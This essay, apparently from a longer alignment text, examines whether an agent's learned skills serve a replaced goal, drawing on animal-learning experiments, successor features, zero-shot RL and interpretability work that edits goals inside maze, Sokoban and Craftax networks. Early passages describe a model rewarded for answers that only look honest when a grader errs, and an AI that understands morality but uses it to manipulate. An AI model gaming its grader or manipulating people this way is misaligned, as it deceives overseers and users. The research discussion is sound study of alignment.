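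In his response to *Superintelligence*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis argued that understanding human ethics would be one of the easier problems in AI. As a minimum standard, he proposed choosing some admirable dead people and telling an AI not to do anything most of them would have seriously disapproved of. He accepted that the AI would need a very powerful understanding to follow this instruction. Current language models can make sensible guesses about what a well-known historical figure would have condemned, so he seems to have been largely right that an AI could learn the concepts.

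Davis also found it hard to see why an AI that understood human morality would be difficult to make moral. Bostrom had already answered this in the book, where he argued that an AI could know exactly what people meant and be indifferent to it. Davis's own point that an AI would need a good understanding of morality to manipulate people supports Bostrom, because a manipulator uses that understanding without acting morally. A successful con artist knows what honesty is, just as biology students know what fitness is without wanting to maximise it.

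A language model also has several concepts close to honesty, including what people call honest and what a grader will accept as honest. As with the robot in the yard, rewards can't separate these concepts as long as the grader never makes a mistake. When the grader does make one, the model is rewarded for an answer that only looks honest. Understanding the word "honest" very well doesn't prevent this, and may even help the model produce such answers.

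Byrnes doesn't think recent progress in AI solves the problem either. According to a summary of *New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, he is concerned with future systems that learn continually, plan with a world model and have explicit reward functions. If such a system started with random connections, its developers would face much the same problem as the newborn's designer. If they built it around a language model, they could start with the model's concept of honesty, but they would still have to make the system care about honesty rather than the grader's opinion.

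## When an agent's goal changes, do its skills serve the new goal at once?

Suppose the designer replaces an agent's goal, and the agent fully understands the new one. The agent still has everything it learned under the old goal, but whether it can use this immediately depends on how it stored it.

Suppose the robot in the yard has spent months carrying planks to the stream, and its designer now wants them stacked by the shed. A model-based robot can head for the shed at once if the shed is on its map, but a model-free one will keep heading for the stream until new rewards have changed its estimates.

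### Storing what each route brings

An agent can also store its experience in a form between a map and a set of scores. In 1993 the neuroscientist Peter Dayan proposed the successor representation, in which an agent records, for each place, how much time it expects to spend in every other place if it keeps behaving as it does now. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, extended this from places to anything an agent might care about, such as food or water, and called the resulting totals successor features.

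They start by splitting the reward for a single step into two lists of numbers:

r = φ · w

Here φ (phi) records what the agent gets on that step, such as units of food and of water, and w records how much it currently wants each. The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. The total reward, with later rewards counting for less, is then

φ₁·w + γφ₂·w + γ²φ₃·w + … = (φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + …)·w

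The list w is the same in every term, so it can come outside the brackets. What the agent expects the part inside the brackets to be, if it takes an action and then follows its usual policy, is ψ (psi), the successor features of that action. The value of the action is therefore

Q = ψ · w

The agent learns ψ from experience. When its wants change, it can multiply the same ψ by a new w.

An animal is at a fork where route A leads to 2 units of food and route B to 1 unit of water. Without discounting, ψ is (2, 0) for A and (0, 1) for B. When the animal is hungry, w is (1, 0), and when it is thirsty, w is (0, 1).

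| Route | Food | Water | Value when hungry | Value when thirsty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The animal takes route A when it is hungry and switches to B as soon as it is thirsty, without having to try either route again. A model-free animal that had learned while hungry would have stored only the 2 and the 0 in the fourth column. Thirst wouldn't change those numbers, so the animal would keep taking route A until it happened to try B.

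Suppose the animal needs salt for the first time, and the only salt is on a third path that neither route reaches. With salt added to the lists, ψ is (2, 0, 0) for A and (0, 1, 0) for B. The new w is (0, 0, 1), so both routes are worth 0, and the animal has learned no way to get the salt it wants. If it had a map that showed the salt, it could plan a route there.

An agent can also fail to serve a new want because it never tracked what that want depends on. If route B ran past some salt but the animal had recorded only food and water, ψ would contain no number for salt that the new want could multiply. A follow-up, *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018), shows that some performance guarantees still hold when the agent's features can't fully express the new reward, but these guarantees can't give the animal a route to salt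 it has never recorded.

Successor features also depend on where the agent's actions lead. If a landslide blocks route A, the animal's record of 2 units of food is out of date, and changing w won't correct it. The three kinds of agent therefore differ in what they can cope with:

| What the agent stores | Its wants change | The routes change |
|---|---|---|
| A world model | Adapts at once | Adapts once it knows of the change |
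| Successor features | Adapts at once | Must relearn where its actions lead |
| A score for each action | Must relearn | Must relearn |

*Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, which applies learning theory to therapy for autism, makes much the same predictions about what happens when a reward loses its value. An experimenter can use these predictions to work out how an animal stores its skills, by changing what the animal wants and watching what it does next. But an animal that adapts at once isn't necessarily planning. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* explains that an agent can learn a successor representation with the same kind of trial-by-trial updates that a model-free agent uses, and still make choices that look planned.

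### Learning a maze before it contains food

In 1930 the psychologists Edward Tolman and C. H. Honzik put hungry rats through a maze with 14 T-junctions, once a day. One group found food at the end every day and another never did. A third group found none until day 11. According to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, a textbook figure based on Tolman and Honzik's data, the third group had found food only once but did as well on day 12 as the rats that had found it from the start.

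Tolman and Honzik concluded that the rats had learned the layout while wandering, but didn't use this knowledge until they had a reason to. Psychologists call this latent learning. Their finding suggests that an agent can acquire knowledge before it has the goal the knowledge will serve.

*Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps* (Jensen, 2006) reviewed 48 introductory psychology textbooks and criticised their common assertion that these experiments prove learning needs no reward. It also rejected the claim that only a mental map could explain the results. The rats without food may have found other things rewarding, such as getting out of the maze at the end of each trial. And a rat that had stored only where its own wanderings tended to lead would still improve quickly after finding food, because it could combine that record with the new reward. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent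 learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* models latent learning in this way. In such a model, the usefulness of the stored knowledge depends on how the animal moved while exploring.

The rats were also hungry throughout, so strictly speaking their goal never changed. The end of the maze just had food in it now. The experiment is good evidence that knowledge can be ready before an agent has a use for it, but it did not test what happens when an animal's wants change, which researchers had to study separately.

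### When rats stop wanting the food

One way to change an animal's goal is to make it dislike something it has learned to work for. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for food. The food was sucrose pellets, according to *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005). Some of the rats then ate pellets and received injections of lithium chloride, which made them ill. After several rounds, these rats ate fewer pellets. The other rats also had pellets and injections, but at separate times, so they had no reason to connect the two.

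The researchers then gave both groups the lever again, but pressing it now produced nothing, so no rat could learn during the test that pressing brought something nasty. The rats that had come to dislike the pellets pressed less than the others. A purely model-free rat would have kept pressing as before, because it had never pressed the lever and then felt ill. These rats must have stored something about what the lever brought them.

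Well-learned actions don't always serve a new goal at once. Psychologists generally expect long training to turn an action into a habit, so that a rat trained to press a lever for food is more likely to keep pressing when it no longer wants the food. How the food is delivered also matters. When the amount depends on how many times the rat presses, it tends to cut back more once the food loses its value. When food becomes available only after unpredictable intervals, pressing faster brings little extra, and the rat is more likely to press out of habit. A designer who changes an agent's goal may therefore find that its most practised routines are the slowest to serve the new one.

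### Finding out how good something is

Even a rat that isn't acting out of habit may not adjust straight away. In 1992 Balleine trained rats, while they were full, to press a lever for a food they had never eaten before. He then tested them when they were hungry, without giving them any food. Hunger made no detectable difference to how much they pressed unless they had previously eaten the food while hungry. It seems that rats have to eat a food while hungry to learn that it is worth more to them then.

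Dickinson and Balleine call this incentive learning. They found the same thing with illness in 1991, when they let thirsty rats press a lever for sugar solution in a single session and then made them ill. In a later test, only the rats that had tasted the sugar again since the illness pressed less. In their view, the illness changed how the sugar would taste, but a rat couldn't act on this change until it had tasted the sugar and disliked it.

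In terms of successor features, these rats know what the lever brings (ψ), and their bodies now need something different, but they still choose using the old weights (w). The agent in the formula receives its new w as soon as its wants change, whereas a rat may have to learn it.

The psychologist Robert Rescorla found evidence against this in 1992 and 1994. He trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and pull a chain for another, then made them ill once after they ate one of the foods. The rats then performed the action that had produced that food less often, even though they hadn't tasted the food since becoming ill.

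Balleine and colleagues think the disagreement arose because rats in their own early experiments had to press the lever and then push open a panel to reach the food. After an illness or a change in hunger, the rats changed how often they pushed the panel, whether or not they had tasted the food again, but not how often they pressed the lever. Rescorla's apparatus had no panel, so pressing the lever was the last thing a rat did before getting food. When Balleine and colleagues removed the panel from their own apparatus, lever pressing also began to respond directly to changes in hunger.

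They tested this explanation with 16 thirsty rats, which had to perform two actions in order. Half pulled a chain and then pressed a lever, and the other half did the reverse. The rats earned water this way for 15 sessions, then sugar solution for a single 30-minute session. Straight afterwards, eight rats received lithium chloride, which made them ill. The other eight received it six hours later, too late for them to connect the illness with the sugar.

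The next day, with no sugar available, the two groups performed the first action equally often, but the rats that had become ill straight away performed the second action less often. In a second experiment, all the rats became ill straight away, then half tasted the sugar again and half tasted only water. The rats that tasted the sugar again performed the first action less often than the others, but the extra taste made no further difference to the second action. So the change in what the rats wanted reduced the second action at once, but reduced the first only after they had tasted the sugar again.

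### Wanting salt for the first time

A striking example of an immediate change comes from Robinson and Berridge (2013), *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*. They kept 12 rats in a chamber where metal levers came out of the walls. One lever always appeared just before a sugar solution flowed into the rat's mouth through a tube. Another appeared before a solution about three times as salty as seawater, which the rats found disgusting. A third was followed by neither solution. The rats soon learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever and to turn away from the salt lever, with some pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

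After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that make the body behave as if it is short of sodium. None of the rats had been short of sodium before, because laboratory food contains plenty. The next day, the salt lever came out but no salt followed. The rats went to it the first time it appeared, and sniffed and nibbled it. They pressed it over 1,000% more than on any earlier day, though they had only ever found the salt disgusting.

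Only the rats' response to the salt lever changed. They approached the sugar lever about as much as before and still ignored the lever that predicted nothing. When Robinson and Berridge later gave them the salt solution, the rats licked their lips and paws as they did with sugar. That night they drank an average of 20.67 ml of a weaker salt solution, compared with 2.67 ml in their normal state. A few days later, when their sodium had returned to normal, they were much less attracted to the salt lever, again without having tasted the very salty solution in between.

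*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* describes this kind of change with a number κ (kappa), which represents the state of the body and brain. Leaving out any later rewards, the attraction of a cue is roughly

learned value + log κ

When κ is 1, its logarithm is 0 and the cue keeps its learned value. If the salt lever has a learned value of −2 and κ rises to 20, the attraction becomes about +1. The formula describes this switch but doesn't explain why it happened only for the salt lever. To respond that selectively, the rat has to remember that this lever meant a salty taste.

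### How both results can be true

A rat has to taste food to discover that hunger makes it better, but doesn't have to taste salt to be drawn to it, because the rats had different tasks in the two experiments. In Robinson and Berridge's, the salt arrived whatever the rat did, and the lever was only a signal. The lever's appearance reminded the rat of a salty taste, and its need for sodium made that taste attractive, so it approached the lever as it approaches other attractive things.

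A rat that has to press a lever to get food, by contrast, has to decide whether the food is worth the effort, and it seems to do this by remembering how good the food was. If it has only eaten the food when full, it remembers the food as not very good, and becoming hungry doesn't change that memory. Robinson and Berridge mention earlier experiments in which rats short of sodium failed to perform actions that would have brought them salt until they had tasted it while short of sodium. They suggest that the distinctive signal made the difference in their own experiment.

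This also fits the results with two actions in a row. The last action before a reward happens close to the smell, sight or expected taste of the food, so a change in need can affect it directly, while an earlier action depends more on the remembered value of the food.

The distinction between signals and actions isn't absolute, though. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* reports that rats short of sodium for the first time can also perform more of the actions they associate with salt, before they have had a chance to learn its new value. Robinson and Berridge cite similar results for pressing a lever paired with salt, but that lever is both a signal for salt and the means of getting it, so rats might press it mostly because they find it attractive.

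Salt may also be an unusually favourable case. Wild animals often run short of it, and they have evolved hormones and brain circuits that respond to the shortage. Robinson and Berridge mention reports of Kenyan elephants that follow the smell of volcanic smoke to a mountain where they have eaten salty rock before. A designer who gives an accountant a desire for a bridge can't rely on an inherited mechanism to make the right things attractive. The accountant might notice every bridge on her way to work from the first morning, but that wouldn't give her a sense of how much a year of evening classes was worth. Unlike a rat, though, she can reason about that without trying the classes first.

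### New rewards and new routes

People can imagine the results of their actions, so they might adapt equally well to any change they know about. Ida Momennejad and colleagues tested this in 2017 with a task that can distinguish planning from the successor representation. As *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes, participants first see two sequences of three pictures, each ending in a different reward. For example, pictures 1, 3 and 5 might lead to $10, and pictures 2, 4 and 6 to $1. A participant who can choose where to start should choose picture 1.

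The participants then see the sequences again, but starting from the second picture. In one version of the task, the rewards are swapped, so 3 and 5 now lead to $1, and 4 and 6 to $10. In the other version, each last picture keeps its reward but the routes change, so 3 leads to 6 and 4 leads to 5. In both versions, it is now better to start from picture 2. The participants haven't seen pictures 1 or 2 since the change, so they have to work this out by combining what they learned before and after it.

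Someone who plans through the whole sequence can do this in both versions. Someone who relies on a successor representation has stored that picture 1 leads to 5 and picture 2 leads to 6. If the rewards change, she only has to attach the new amounts to 5 and 6, but if the routes change, her stored record is wrong and she will keep choosing picture 1.

Momennejad and colleagues found that people adapted better to changed rewards than to changed routes. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* presents the difficulty with changed routes as evidence that human behaviour isn't fully goal-directed, and quotes the researchers' description of it as a "subtler, more cognitive notion of habit". If people planned everything from scratch, they should have done equally well in both versions. They probably combine some planning with stored expectations about where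 things lead. Another possible explanation is that a new order of pictures is harder to remember than a new amount of money.

This is fairly good news for a designer who wants to change a person's goal without changing the world around them. After years in the same town, the accountant knows which official deals with which form, and she can use that knowledge for the bridge on the first morning. She would have more trouble if her goal stayed the same but the council reorganised its departments.

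### Agents built to take new goals

Most trained neural networks don't store their goals separately, where a designer could change them, but researchers have built some agents that do. Barreto and colleagues built one that reuses the policies it learned for earlier goals. When given a new goal, w, it calculates how good each available action would be if it then followed each of its old policies, and takes the action with the highest result. They call this generalised policy improvement, and prove that, if the agent's estimates are exact, it does at least as well on the new goal as any of its old policies would.

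An agent can do better than any of the policies it has learned. Suppose it passes through two junctions. At the first, left gives 2 units of food and right gives 1 unit of water. At the second, left gives 1 unit of food and right gives 3 units of water. The agent has learned one policy for getting food, which always goes left, and one for getting water, which always goes right. Now it wants food and water equally. The food policy would give 3 units in total and the water policy 4. But at the first junction, the agent calculates that going left and then following the water policy would give 2 + 3 = 5, so it goes left and then right, a route it had never followed before.

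Barreto and colleagues also prove a limit on how much reward the agent can lose compared with the best possible policy for the new goal:

loss ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × (φ_max × d + ε)

Here φ_max is the largest magnitude the list φ can have, d is the distance between the new w and the nearest w for which the agent has learned the best policy, and ε is the largest error in its estimates. If γ is 0.9, φ_max is 1 and the estimates are exact, the loss is at most 20d. After a small shift in what the agent wants, with d at 0.1, it loses at most 2. But if the agent has learned only to find food, with w at (1, 0), and now wants only water, with w at (0, 1), d is about 1.41 and the limit is about 28. The total reward must lie between −10 and 10, so no policy could lose more than 20, and the theorem guarantees nothing. The agent may still do well at finding water, but only if it happened to learn where the water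 was while searching for food.

In one experiment, a simulated agent had to cross four rooms, picking up good objects and avoiding bad ones. There were three kinds of object, and every 20,000 steps the researchers randomly changed how good or bad each kind was, giving 250 tasks in total. The agent with successor features earned more than twice as much reward on average as an agent that reused old policies in another way. That second agent earned about twice as much as an ordinary model-free learner. The successor-feature agent did well even when it had to learn the features from the first 20 tasks.

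In another experiment, a simulated robot arm had to reach 12 targets but could practise with only four. As it practised, it also got better at reaching the other eight, so its skill served goals it had never trained for. However, the researchers had chosen the arm's features to be its distances from all 12 targets, so they had in effect built its possible goals into it in advance.

### Preparing for any reward

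In *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, Touati and Ollivier (2021) tried to remove the need to choose the features by hand. They describe an agent that explores without any rewards and can then pursue whichever reward a designer specifies. Researchers call this zero-shot reinforcement learning because the agent gets no practice with the new reward before acting on it.

The agent learns a forward representation, F, and a backward representation, B. B describes each situation as something an agent might reach. F describes what lies ahead if the agent takes a given action and then follows a given policy. Multiplying F by B gives an estimate of how often the agent will reach each situation, with later visits counting for less. The agent has a family of policies, each labeled by a list of numbers, z.

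To give the agent a goal, the designer multiplies the description of each situation by the reward there and adds up the results:

z = BR

The agent then follows the policy with that label. Since F times B estimates future visits, F times z estimates future reward, and the agent can take the action with the highest estimate without planning a route. According to the main theorem, as restated in *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026), this policy is optimal for any bounded reward if F and B predict the visits exactly and every policy in the family is optimal for the reward its label represents.

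Real agents don't meet these conditions exactly. F and B are lists of limited length and may be too short to capture everything about where each policy leads. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) shows when exact representations can exist and proposes a variant that is easier to train. In tests on 10 simulated control problems, the variant did 24% better on average than the original method at goals it had not trained for. The resulting policies were also a good starting point for further training, which is useful when the first attempt at a new goal is decent but not good enough.

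The agent also prepares for new goals more than the phrase "without rewards" suggests. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the method "pseudo reward-free", because the agent needs labels for possible tasks while it trains. The agent improves its policies for a wide range of made-up goals, so it already has a suitable policy when the designer chooses a real one.

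*Soft Forward-Backward Representations* also identifies goals that the original method can miss because they aren't simply sums of rewards. For instance, if a guard should divide her time equally between two gates, success depends on her overall pattern of visits, so a policy that always goes to the better gate will fail. The 2026 method uses a richer set of policies, including more random ones, and can in theory handle such goals.

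According to *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025), these methods also require the designer to specify the reward completely before the agent acts. If a prize is 60% likely to be behind the left door and 40% likely to be behind the right one, the agent will go to the left door and stay there. It has no policy for looking first and then changing course, as a planner that understood the value of information would. The paper argues that a designer who knows roughly which goals are likely can do better by training the agent's features for those goals, but it also finds that these features tend to become too specialised.

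All of this also depends on the agent's experience. Touati and Ollivier assume that the agent either has a good way to explore or can learn from a stored record of experience. A robot that has never crossed the stream will have learned nothing about the far bank, so a new goal there will give it a label z but no useful policy. The designer can change z instantly, but the robot would still have to spend time on the far bank to learn how to reach the goal.

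## Can the goal of a trained neural network be replaced?

Most trained neural networks, unlike agents built on successor features, have no separate list of goals that a designer could overwrite. A network turns an input into an output by passing it in stages through its weights, which are numbers that training adjusts. The numbers produced at each stage are called activations, and they depend on the input. A designer might still be able to replace a network's goal and keep its skills if the network happens to store them in different places.

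### Retargeting the search

Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, proposes doing this on purpose. He imagines that researchers have excellent interpretability tools, meaning tools for working out what the numbers inside a network do. They could then "retarget the search" in three steps:

1. Find the network's own concept of whatever the designer wants it to pursue.
2. Find the process inside the network that takes in a goal and returns a plan.
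3. Rewire that process, or set its input, so that it plans for the chosen concept.

If someone could do this to the accountant, they would find her concept of a bridge and whatever in her brain does the planning, and connect the two. She would then plan for the bridge as well as she had ever planned an audit.

The proposal makes two assumptions. The first is that the network has a concept close to the one the designer has in mind. Wentworth expects this because he thinks many concepts are natural, meaning that very different learners will arrive at them by studying the same world. The second is that training has given the network a general search process, which can plan for many different goals. He expects this because planning breaks down into smaller problems. A robot taking a plank to the stream has to work out how to reach the gate, and then how to get from the gate to the bank. A single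 process that can solve all these smaller problems is useful, and it already accepts different goals.

Wentworth admits that the details would be harder than the outline. Researchers might have to write the goal in the network's internal language instead of picking out a ready-made concept. They would probably need to redirect the search repeatedly during training, so that the network didn't become capable while it still had the wrong goal. They would also have to choose the right goal. He wouldn't trust the method with a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong goal could be disastrous.

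Retargeting the search is still the last step of his typical plan in *The Plan* (2025), his yearly research update, but the theory of natural concepts it depends on is unfinished. One reader replied that concepts such as love and humour may be natural only to minds built like ours. The reader also found it hard to imagine how anyone would point a search at what people would want on reflection, even in a network that had the concept. This is the pointers problem again, and it is much less serious for a goal like building a bridge.

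### Does training produce a general search?

In the discussion of *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah doubted that the networks people care about will contain a general search. He considers the idea a very specific claim about how intelligence works, with little evidence for it. He also thinks search is inefficient compared with heuristics, rules of thumb that go straight to a decent answer. A network that can do 10¹⁵ calculations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten plans, or a million, but then most of the skill is in coming up with good plans.

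Suppose the robot in the yard always thinks of ten routes and takes the best one. After months of carrying planks to the stream, all ten routes it thinks of lead to the stream. If its designer changes the goal to the shed, the robot will take whichever of those ten routes passes closest to the shed.

Wentworth replied that Shah seemed to be picturing a search that guesses whole plans and throws away the bad ones. People planning a trip to the shops look for a free hour first and then choose a shop near wherever they will be, rather than imagining thousands of complete trips. Computers can also search without guessing whole plans, and a standard method called A* (pronounced "A star") became the main example in the argument.

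### When the guide still points to the old goal

A* finds a short route by giving each square it could examine next a score:

score = steps taken to reach the square + estimated steps left to the goal

It always examines the square with the lowest score, and it stops when that square is the goal. The estimate is called the heuristic. On a grid, a good heuristic is the number of squares across plus the number up or down to the goal, ignoring walls.

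Suppose an agent stands in the middle of an empty five-by-five grid, with its goal two squares to the right, at the edge. The designer then moves the goal to the opposite edge, two squares to the agent's left, and changes the test for success to match. But the agent keeps its old estimate, which still gives the distance to the right-hand square.

The square to the agent's right scores 1 + 1 = 2, and the square to its left scores 1 + 3 = 4, so the agent looks to the right first. It reaches the old goal, finds that this is no longer the goal, and keeps searching. The new goal scores 2 + 4 = 6, so the agent must first examine every square that scores less than 6. There are ten of these: the three from the middle to the old goal, the six directly above and below those three, and the one to the left of the middle.

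| Estimate the agent uses | Squares examined, including the new goal |
|---|---|
| Distance to the new goal | 3 |
| No estimate | 6 to 13 |
| Distance to the old goal | 11 to 19 |

The ranges depend on how the agent breaks ties. The agent still finds a shortest route to the new goal, but more slowly than if it had no estimate at all. If it could examine only ten squares before moving, it would never find the new goal, although it could easily find the old one. It has lost much of its competence even though its search process is general and the designer has given it the right goal.

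Shah objects that retargeting would require changing the heuristic as well as the goal, and that nobody knows how to do this for the very specialised heuristics a powerful AI would need. Wentworth answers that a system can generate heuristics automatically. An agent that calculates its distance from the goal each time will update its estimate as soon as the goal changes, whereas 25 separate numbers stored during training, one for each square, would all stay the same. Wentworth also thinks many heuristics depend on the surroundings and hardly at all on the goal. For example, knowing that the yard has only one gate helps with any errand beyond that gate.

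Another participant in the discussion made Shah's point with Stockfish, a chess engine that combines search with specialised ways of judging who is likely to win. If someone changed its goal to maximising the largest number of pawns it ever had, those judgements would be useless, and it would have to recalculate its stored endgame tables. That exact goal is trivial, because a player starts with eight pawns and can never have more, but the objection works for a goal like finishing with as many pawns as possible. Stockfish could still search for moves that save pawns, but it would have to learn from scratch which positions make pawns easier to keep.

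The same participant thinks a retargeted AI would therefore lose to AIs with heuristics made for their goals. The participant compares this to people, who could in theory devote themselves to making large iron cubes but are far better at seeking status. Someone else replied that an AI could pursue its new goal inefficiently and still do well enough if it had few rivals. Both could be right, in which case retargeting would give the designer an agent that tries to do what she wants and plans reasonably well, but lacks the expertise it had under its old goal.

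Shah and Wentworth partly agreed in the end. Shah pointed out that if a system uses search as a tool, some other part of it must decide what to search for. Wentworth said that a designer should change that part, by replacing only the goal of the "outermost call", the search that starts all the others. The system would remain free to set smaller goals for itself. Shah accepted that a trained network could be built this way, and saw no strong reason why retargeting would fail if it were. He still expected real systems to depend more on specialised knowledge, with search playing a minor part.

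### Could anyone retarget an adult?

Shah also asked whether researchers could easily retarget an adult human if they understood the brain completely and could edit it. He expected they could not. Wentworth thought they basically could, though the result would be quite unlike a normal person.

Wentworth's evidence is the variety of tasks people can take on. He lists some that a colleague had handled in the previous couple of years, including finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, dealing with neighbours' complaints at a party, and shipping books abroad by Christmas. The colleague had done many of them only once, so he couldn't have had a practised routine for each. Wentworth concedes that most people mostly act on stored habits and seldom use this general ability.

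The list is good evidence that an adult can plan for unfamiliar goals, but weaker evidence that anyone could replace what the adult ultimately wants. The colleague did these tasks as part of his job, and he presumably had his own reasons for doing that job. An accountant likewise has her own reasons for preparing a client's tax return, even if she doesn't care how much tax the client pays. Replacing her ultimate goal might also damage skills that depend on her other wants. She may be good at calming angry clients partly because she dislikes upsetting people. If she came to care only about the bridge, she would have to work out deliberately how to calm them, which she used to do by feeling.

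### Moving the cheese inside a network

Researchers can edit small networks this way, though not an adult's brain. *Looking for Goal Representations in an RL Agent Update Post* divides the work into finding where a network stores its goal and changing that goal, and suggests that finding it may not require understanding the whole search process.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, tried both on a network with 3.5 million weights that other researchers had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in or near the top right-hand corner. When it was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the corner.

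Mini and colleagues looked at about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner diverged. Using three measurements of distance, they predicted the network's choice correctly 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. One was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which helped predict the choice even after they controlled for the number of steps. The network therefore seems to have at least two goals, and to pursue the cheese more strongly when it is nearby. A designer who wanted to replace the network's goal would have to deal with both.

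The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations that works like a rough map of the maze. The researchers found 11 that were active where the cheese was. To check whether these channels affected the network's choices, they replaced the activations in them with ones from other mazes. This changed the network's most likely move at the fork in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

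They then set one of the 32,768 activations at that stage, in a single channel, to a high value. The network often walked to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. It had no training for this and used the maze-solving skill it already had.

But the control was only partial. Mini and colleagues measured how likely the network was to go straight to each chosen square, using a kind of average over the steps to adjust for distance. The result was 0.647 when they changed one channel and 0.695 when they changed all 11. These are per-step figures, so at 0.647 the network would go straight to a target ten steps away only about 1.3% of the time, though it may still get there after some wandering. Squares far from the usual route to the corner were harder to reach. Moving the real cheese worked better than any of the edits, so the network probably has other ways of tracking it that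 the researchers didn't find.

It's also unclear whether they changed the network's goal. They describe the channels as representing a goal, but the edits may only have changed where the network represents the cheese as being. After they copied in activations from another maze, the network behaved as though the cheese were where it had been in that maze. They also recorded how the activations differed with and without cheese. Subtracting the difference often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, but adding it didn't make the network seek cheese more. If someone convinced the accountant that the river ran past the railway station, she would plan her bridge there, but she would still want the same thing.

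### A planner that keeps its goal

The maze study leaves open whether training can produce a search process. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for one in a network trained to play Sokoban. In this puzzle, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an eight-by-eight grid. Thinking ahead helps because the player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

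The researchers trained the network by a model-free method, then trained simple classifiers, called probes, on its activations. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would next step onto it, and from which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would next push a box off it, and in which direction. The probes predicted far better from the network's activations than from the picture of the puzzle alone. Together, their predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

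The routes looked like plans in progress. The network extended some forwards from a box and others backwards from a target, and it seemed to drop routes that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made it stand still for five steps before its first move, the predicted routes became more accurate, as we would expect if it was using the time to plan.

Finally, Bush and colleagues changed the agent's plans. They made 200 puzzles in which the agent could walk a short or a long route to the boxes, and 200 in which it could push one box along a short or a long route. The agent normally takes the short route. They edited its activations to mark the short route as unused and the start of the long route as the route to take. Depending on which of the network's three layers they edited, the agent solved the puzzle by the long route in 90% to 99% of cases for walking and 56% to 81% for pushing.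 With random edits of similar size, it did so in 28% to 34% of cases for walking and 4% to 32% for pushing.

This is good evidence that a model-free method can produce an agent that plans, so a designer can't tell how an agent stores its skills from the training method alone. It also weakens Shah's doubt that training would produce search at all. But it supports only part of what Wentworth needs. The edits changed the agent's route, but it still put every box on a target. Its planning also seems specific to boxes and targets. It coped with extra boxes and walls that appeared partway through, but nobody has shown that it could plan for anything else. The network's memory has the same layout as the puzzle grid, which probably made such planning easier to learn. Bush and colleagues leave open whether a more ordinary network would learn to plan in a more ordinary setting.

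### New reflexes for old

Sokoban is a poor place to test new goals because it offers so few other goals to pursue. In *Searching for Goals* (2025), Bush describes preliminary work on an agent in Craftax, a simplified game based on Minecraft, where players gather materials, make tools and fight monsters. The agent was a network with about 5 million weights, trained for a billion steps.

He first looked for goals in the agent's activations by training probes to predict what it would achieve, collect, make or interact with next. The probes were accurate, but so were probes trained only on the agent's observations, because a sensible player's next action is usually obvious from the situation. When he used the probes to edit the activations, as Mini and colleagues had done with the cheese, the agent didn't take up new goals.

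He then tried changing the agent's weights. He made copies of the agent and trained each for another 50 million steps with a different reward. According to *Can We Change the Goals of a Toy RL Agent*, another version of the same report, there were 12 of these rewards, including ones for killing cows, making torches, mining coal and placing stones on water, which amounts to building bridges. He found the weights that had changed most in each copy and transferred only those to the original agent. Transferring between 500 and 50,000 weights, at most 1% of the total, was enough to make the original agent do as well at the new task as the fully retrained copy.

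The transferred weights for hunting zombies overlapped a good deal with those for hunting skeletons, a task that requires similar skills. When Bush transferred the weights for two tasks together, the agent mostly pursued both.

The few hundred transferred weights came from 50 million steps of practice under the new reward, so a designer has to do that training before there is anything to transfer. The agent also already had reasons to do all 12 things in the ordinary game. For example, it laid stones across water to get to the other side. Bush thinks the transfer probably strengthened reflexes the agent already had, such as mining coal when it sees some, and didn't redirect any long-term planning. He found no common set of weights that a designer could edit to give the agent any goal they chose.

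These three studies cover small networks in simple worlds, and none of them carries out all of Wentworth's steps. Mini and colleagues found something like a target but no general search. The Sokoban study found a search but did not change its goal. Bush found neither a target nor a search in Craftax and had to go back to training.

### Setting a goal in words

A designer can give a large language model a task by typing a request, without finding anything inside the model or changing its weights. If she asks for a footbridge design for a river 12 metres wide, the model will start work on one. If she then asks for a tunnel, it will switch to that. It can use everything it has learned about soil and concrete for either task.

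Instructing a language model redirects its skill faster than the methods in the other cases, but it depends on what the model has already learned. The model has read about a vast range of human goals, and its developers have trained it to do what users ask. Bush suggests that this could make agents based on language models easier to retarget than his Craftax agent, because they may already have learned goals about anything a designer would want. The instruction adds no skill, so a model that can't calculate the load on a beam still can't do it when asked to design a bridge.

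It is less clear whether an instruction changes what the model values. During the task, a model asked to design a bridge may pass the loose test of motivation by favouring actions it believes will lead to a bridge. It may look up prices, notice that its first design is too heavy, and start again. But when the user asks for something else, it drops the bridge and does nothing to protect that goal, whereas an agent would protect a final goal. The model also often refuses requests its developers trained it to refuse, so something other than the latest instruction must also influence what it does.

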